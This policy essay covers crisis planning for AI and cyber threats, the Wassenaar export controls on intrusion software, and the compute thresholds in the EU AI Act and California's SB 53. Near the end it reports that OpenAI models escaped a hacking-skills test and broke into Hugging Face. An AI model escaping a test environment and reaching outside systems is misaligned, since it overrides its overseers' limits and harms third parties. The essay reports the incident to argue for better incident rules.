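Their alternative, which defence planners have used for decades, starts with what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. It has four steps:

1. Write a varied set of scenarios. The pilot covered biological attacks, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. Within each group the scenarios differ on three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, so that planners do not just choose the crises they already fear.
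2. List the things a government might do, each as an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.
3. Rate each one in each scenario. Would it apply? Could the government do it without preparation? Is there a substitute? How much would it help, and what harm would it do to others?
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for example, favours whatever helps in the most scenarios without serious side effects.

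Suppose, hypothetically, that an order to shut down rented computers applies in six of eight cyber scenarios. It helps in four of them, but in one of those four it would also shut down hospitals, so its no-regret score is three out of eight. The planners don't have to estimate how likely any scenario is.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright, where mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use did best, at 32%. If the general pattern holds, a government could start on coordination before it agrees on which danger is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost little.

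The pilot is too small to support any detailed ranking. The team itself rated 13 of its 65 possible actions, each at most twice, while the full exercise would require judgments on 1,820 combinations of action and scenario. The method also still relies partly on prediction, because giving every scenario equal weight is a choice about which futures matter. Planners can change the result by adding scenarios of one kind. An American list of emergency scenarios shows the danger, because 12 of its 15 concerned terrorism.

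The objection applies more to forecasts and risk registers than to evaluators. The AI Security Institute, for example, was measuring an existing model when it ran Mythos on a simulated network. Mengesha and colleagues accept this. They describe such tests as tripwires and present their method as a supplement to existing work.

The Mythos case supports keeping both. More people to repair open-source code, and faster ways to distribute the repairs, would have been useful whether the jump came in 2026 or 2028, and against human hackers too. The same is true of the AI Security Institute's advice to organisations to install updates promptly, restrict access and keep good logs. But defenders cannot tell from general capacity which flaws to fix first, or from the planning method when to spend more, so somebody still has to test the models.

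Preparation also makes a short warning more useful. The December 2025 report gave four months' notice. A government that needed a year to hire and train a repair team would have been eight months late, even if it had started on the day of publication. A government that already had a small team, and could double it in three months, would have been ready in time.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) combines the two by having public bodies monitor AI's abilities and agree in advance what each warning sign will trigger, such as an independent review or tighter access. These thresholds work only if somebody has the authority and staff to respond. Many countries are not ready to respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than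 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. In the others, an official who learned of an AI-assisted break-in might have no settled place to report it.

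## Legal definitions that missed their target

A government that has the staff and authority to respond to a warning still has to define what its rule covers. Governments acted fairly early on commercial spyware and powerful AI models, but both times they chose a technical definition that fitted badly. The spyware rule covered much of ordinary computer security work. The AI rules depend on how much computation is used to train a model, and by 2026 some of the most advanced models needed less than California's threshold.

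### A control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty. Its members, of which there were 41 in 2013, agree on common lists by consensus at a yearly meeting, and each government then decides which exports to license. According to cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), a new entry has no force until members write it into their own laws.

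In 2011, protesters who entered the offices of Egypt's state security service found an offer to sell it FinFisher, a program that secretly takes over a target's computer. Its maker, Gamma, had offices in Britain. The British government told Gamma in 2012 that it needed an export licence, but only because the program used encryption, which was already on the control list. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, traces the wider controls of December 2013 to separate British and French proposals. The British proposal covered offensive hacking tools, which it called "Advanced Persistent Threat Software".

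The final text defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to take or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program ran instructions from outside. The definition excluded some common tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

Members did not control intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012–2016* gives two reasons: every instance is different, and anyone with an infected device might be committing an export violation. They controlled what people use to make and run it:

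- systems, equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software;
- technology, which includes technical know-how, for developing it.

Access Now, a digital rights group, found in 2015 that the controls were poorly understood, partly because the definition was separate from the list of controlled items. Many readers thought the rule banned exports of malicious programs, when it covered the tools and knowledge behind them.

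### Why security researchers objected

Defenders use the same tools and knowledge as attackers. Companies hire people to test their networks by breaking into them, using software that generates and delivers exploits. To warn a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its product, a researcher has to explain how an attacker could use it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence to send it. Because published information was exempt, it could be legal to post the flaw where attackers could read it but illegal to warn the manufacturer privately without a licence.

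The US draft rule of May 2015 would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for tools that exploited unknown flaws. The Federal Register text also called for a letter from exporters explaining what their product could do. American law can treat sharing technology with a foreign colleague in the same office as an export, so a company might have needed licences for its own staff. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

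The Commerce Department received hundreds of comments by the July deadline, most of them hostile, and dropped the draft. An essay by the security researcher Halvar Flake, collected by cyberwar.nl, was titled "Why changes to Wassenaar make oppression and surveillance easier, not harder". The changes could have that effect if a spyware company with a government customer could afford lawyers and wait for a licence, while independent researchers stopped sharing what they found.

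In 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text. They settled the main points in December 2017:

- "Command and control" replaced the vaguer words about operating and communicating with intrusion software.
- The control on technology no longer applied when people exchanged it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- Software that only installs updates with the owner's permission was exempt.

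The United States published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. An exception lets companies make most exports without applying for a licence, with tighter limits for certain countries and government customers. Exporters lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product to break into a system without its owner's permission.

For spyware, the public warning and proof of the capability both came in 2011. The first widely binding rule followed at the end of 2014, when the European Union applied the text that the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted in 2013. For the next three years, European researchers had to hope that officials would read it narrowly. The control did have some effect on its intended target, since Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, in 2016. But Israel, where the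 better-known NSO Group is based, is not a member of the Arrangement and follows its control lists voluntarily.

### How general-purpose AI upset the EU's draft

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, classified AI mainly by intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, and its maker may not know which one a customer wants it for.

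OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still working on the EU's AI Act. Parliament added duties for the makers of models like the one behind ChatGPT in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on separate rules for them that December. Algolia's *Article 52a* preserves an earlier draft of the main clause, which became Article 51 in the final law. Drafters use numbers like 52a to fit a new article into an existing sequence.

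The negotiators needed a way to single out the most powerful models without knowing what anybody would use them for, so they chose training computation. This is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform while training a model. A common estimate for the main stage of training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to correct the model afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

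That hypothetical model would be just over the European line and far below both American ones.

| Rule | Line | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Developers report their training plans and safety tests to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", so the provider must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
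| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | 10^26 | Developers publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, on the reasoning that a small specialised model might be as dangerous in biology as a large general one. SB 53 has no equivalent threshold.

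### How the line aged

In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. California's definition counts later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as the main run. backslashN (2026) relays a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure does too, so the two numbers are comparable.

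The statement does not name the models that fell below the line. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, notes that "most" does not mean all, so Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, may have been above it. The law may therefore still have covered Mythos when it surprised software maintainers in April. But a definition meant to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" now excludes some of them.

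Better algorithms are the main reason. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency gains were reducing the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The computation needed would drop below California's line almost immediately and below the European one after about 15 months.

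The rate may be slower for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A company trying to match today's best model with a thirty-sixth of the computation might therefore not get the full benefit, though it would still match the model eventually.

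Lawmakers also have to decide what a compute threshold should track. To cover models with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological attack, they have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. At sixfold a year, California's would fall to about 8 × 10^22 operations after four years, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a great many companies could exceed it. To cover only the most advanced models, lawmakers may have to raise the threshold as companies train larger ones. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adopts this second aim, and California's law has much the same one. As its threshold rises, such a law stops covering older models that are still as dangerous as before.

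Spending thresholds become outdated in the same way. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of computation, covering any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. If the computation needed for a given result fell sixfold a year and computing prices stayed constant, a $100 million model would cost about $2.8 million to reproduce two years later. The $100 million test should last longer because it counts the whole company's spending, and a leading developer is unlikely to cut its budget just because each model becomes cheaper. But it would miss a small company that copied the result.

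### A line as a first filter

Defenders of these thresholds usually argue that they only decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers can calculate training computation before there is a model whose abilities they can test. Using this single number also spares small companies and universities from having to prove their models are harmless. Legislators knew that the measure was crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, treated thresholds as imperfect but necessary.

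This defence works well for false alarms. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model's abilities do not justify the "systemic risk" label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Wrongly covering a company in California also imposes a fairly light burden, since SB 53 mostly makes companies publish information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, and SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

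The defence is much weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody takes the closer look. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model by its capabilities or impact, however little computation it used, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. California has no such route. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, but it has to publish reports only on its models that exceed the threshold.

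Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that computation is easy to check. California tells its officials to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify. But Kaplan says public estimates of the computation used for Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders would have placed some models on the wrong side of the threshold, and they learned of the mistake only because Anthropic told them. backslashN worries that this also undermines proposals for international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters.

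### Who can change the definition

A legislature can prepare for a rule becoming outdated by letting someone revise it without a new law. These rules take different approaches.

| Rule | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar lists | All members, by consensus, each year | Members corrected the 2013 text in 2017 |
| 2023 US order | The Commerce Department could replace the technical conditions | It proposed keeping 10^26, and President Trump rescinded the order before a final rule |
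| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object | The line was still 10^25 in July 2026 |
| SB 1047, California's vetoed bill of 2024 | A state agency | Never became law |
| SB 53 | Only the legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The first advice is due by 1 January 2027 |

The Commission's power is the strongest still in force. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, directs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission does not appear to have used this power or to have publicly designated any model below 10^25. It has less reason to hurry than California because its threshold is ten times lower.

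California's SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing threshold that determined which models it covered, according to ETO's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The next bill, SB 53, originally let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly (2025), legislators replaced that power with a yearly report to meet opponents' objections. They also excluded every model below the computing threshold. The law Newsom signed therefore has the weakness he had criticised, and officials have less power to correct it than they would have had under the earlier proposals.

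The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the California Department of Technology must consider, including national and international standards and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027, legislators will still have to pass a bill. With the appropriate threshold falling sixfold a year, a 12-month delay would leave even a well-chosen one six times too high when it took effect.

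Opponents of broad revision powers reasonably worry that a company planning an expensive training run won't know which rules will apply when it finishes. Carey (2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*) argues that "systemic risk" in the EU law is already more a flexible category that stands in for what regulators do not know than a concrete threshold. A fixed numerical threshold gives companies more certainty. A compromise would be to let an agency change the number on a published schedule, with several months' notice.

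A number is also much easier to revise than a description. At the 2013 meeting that produced the intrusion software text, the Wassenaar Arrangement raised one of its limits on exports of powerful computers from 3 to 8 weighted teraflops, a measure of processing speed. That was a routine item in a long list of changes, whereas correcting the description of intrusion software took four years of argument.

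But a new number does not help if the measure itself has stopped working, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised governments to be ready to replace the measure too. One candidate is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. People often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

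Loss is a better measure of a model's ability than the amount of computation, because a better algorithm lowers loss even when computation stays the same. Kaplan supports sharing the data but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

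Newsom has since proposed relying less on any computation threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations he backed in November 2026 for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order dangerous models shut down. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, regardless of how much computation is involved. These are only recommendations, so the 10^26 threshold remains law.

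### Feature, effect or purpose

Lawmakers can define a danger by a technical feature, by its effect or by somebody's purpose.

| Definition | Examples | When people can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Training computation, the 2013 intrusion software text, lists of dangerous agents | Usually before the work starts | The feature may stop tracking the danger, or harmless work may share it |
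| Effect | The seven outcomes in the 2026 US policy on pathogens, "high impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act | After a test or an accident, unless someone can predict the result | The prediction may be wrong |
| Purpose | The chemical treaty's general purpose criterion, the uses listed in the EU's 2021 draft | Once someone states or reveals an aim | People lie, and accidents have no harmful purpose |

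The 2013 text failed because attackers and defenders use the same techniques for different purposes. The computing thresholds are becoming outdated because computation was only ever a proxy for what a model can do. Adding exemptions based on purpose was therefore the right fix for spyware, but it would do little for AI models, whose makers nearly always have a lawful purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a legitimate test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, causing harm that nobody intended. SB 53 did not cover the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The problem may have been the law's definitions of harm rather than its computing threshold. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one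 that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and most of the incidents that companies must report involve death or injury. A break-in that injured nobody could easily fall outside those definitions, even though this one was strong evidence that something worse might happen.

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. One way to do so would be to require reports of any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system. This would define an incident by what the model did, so officials would not have to show intent or wait until somebody was hurt.
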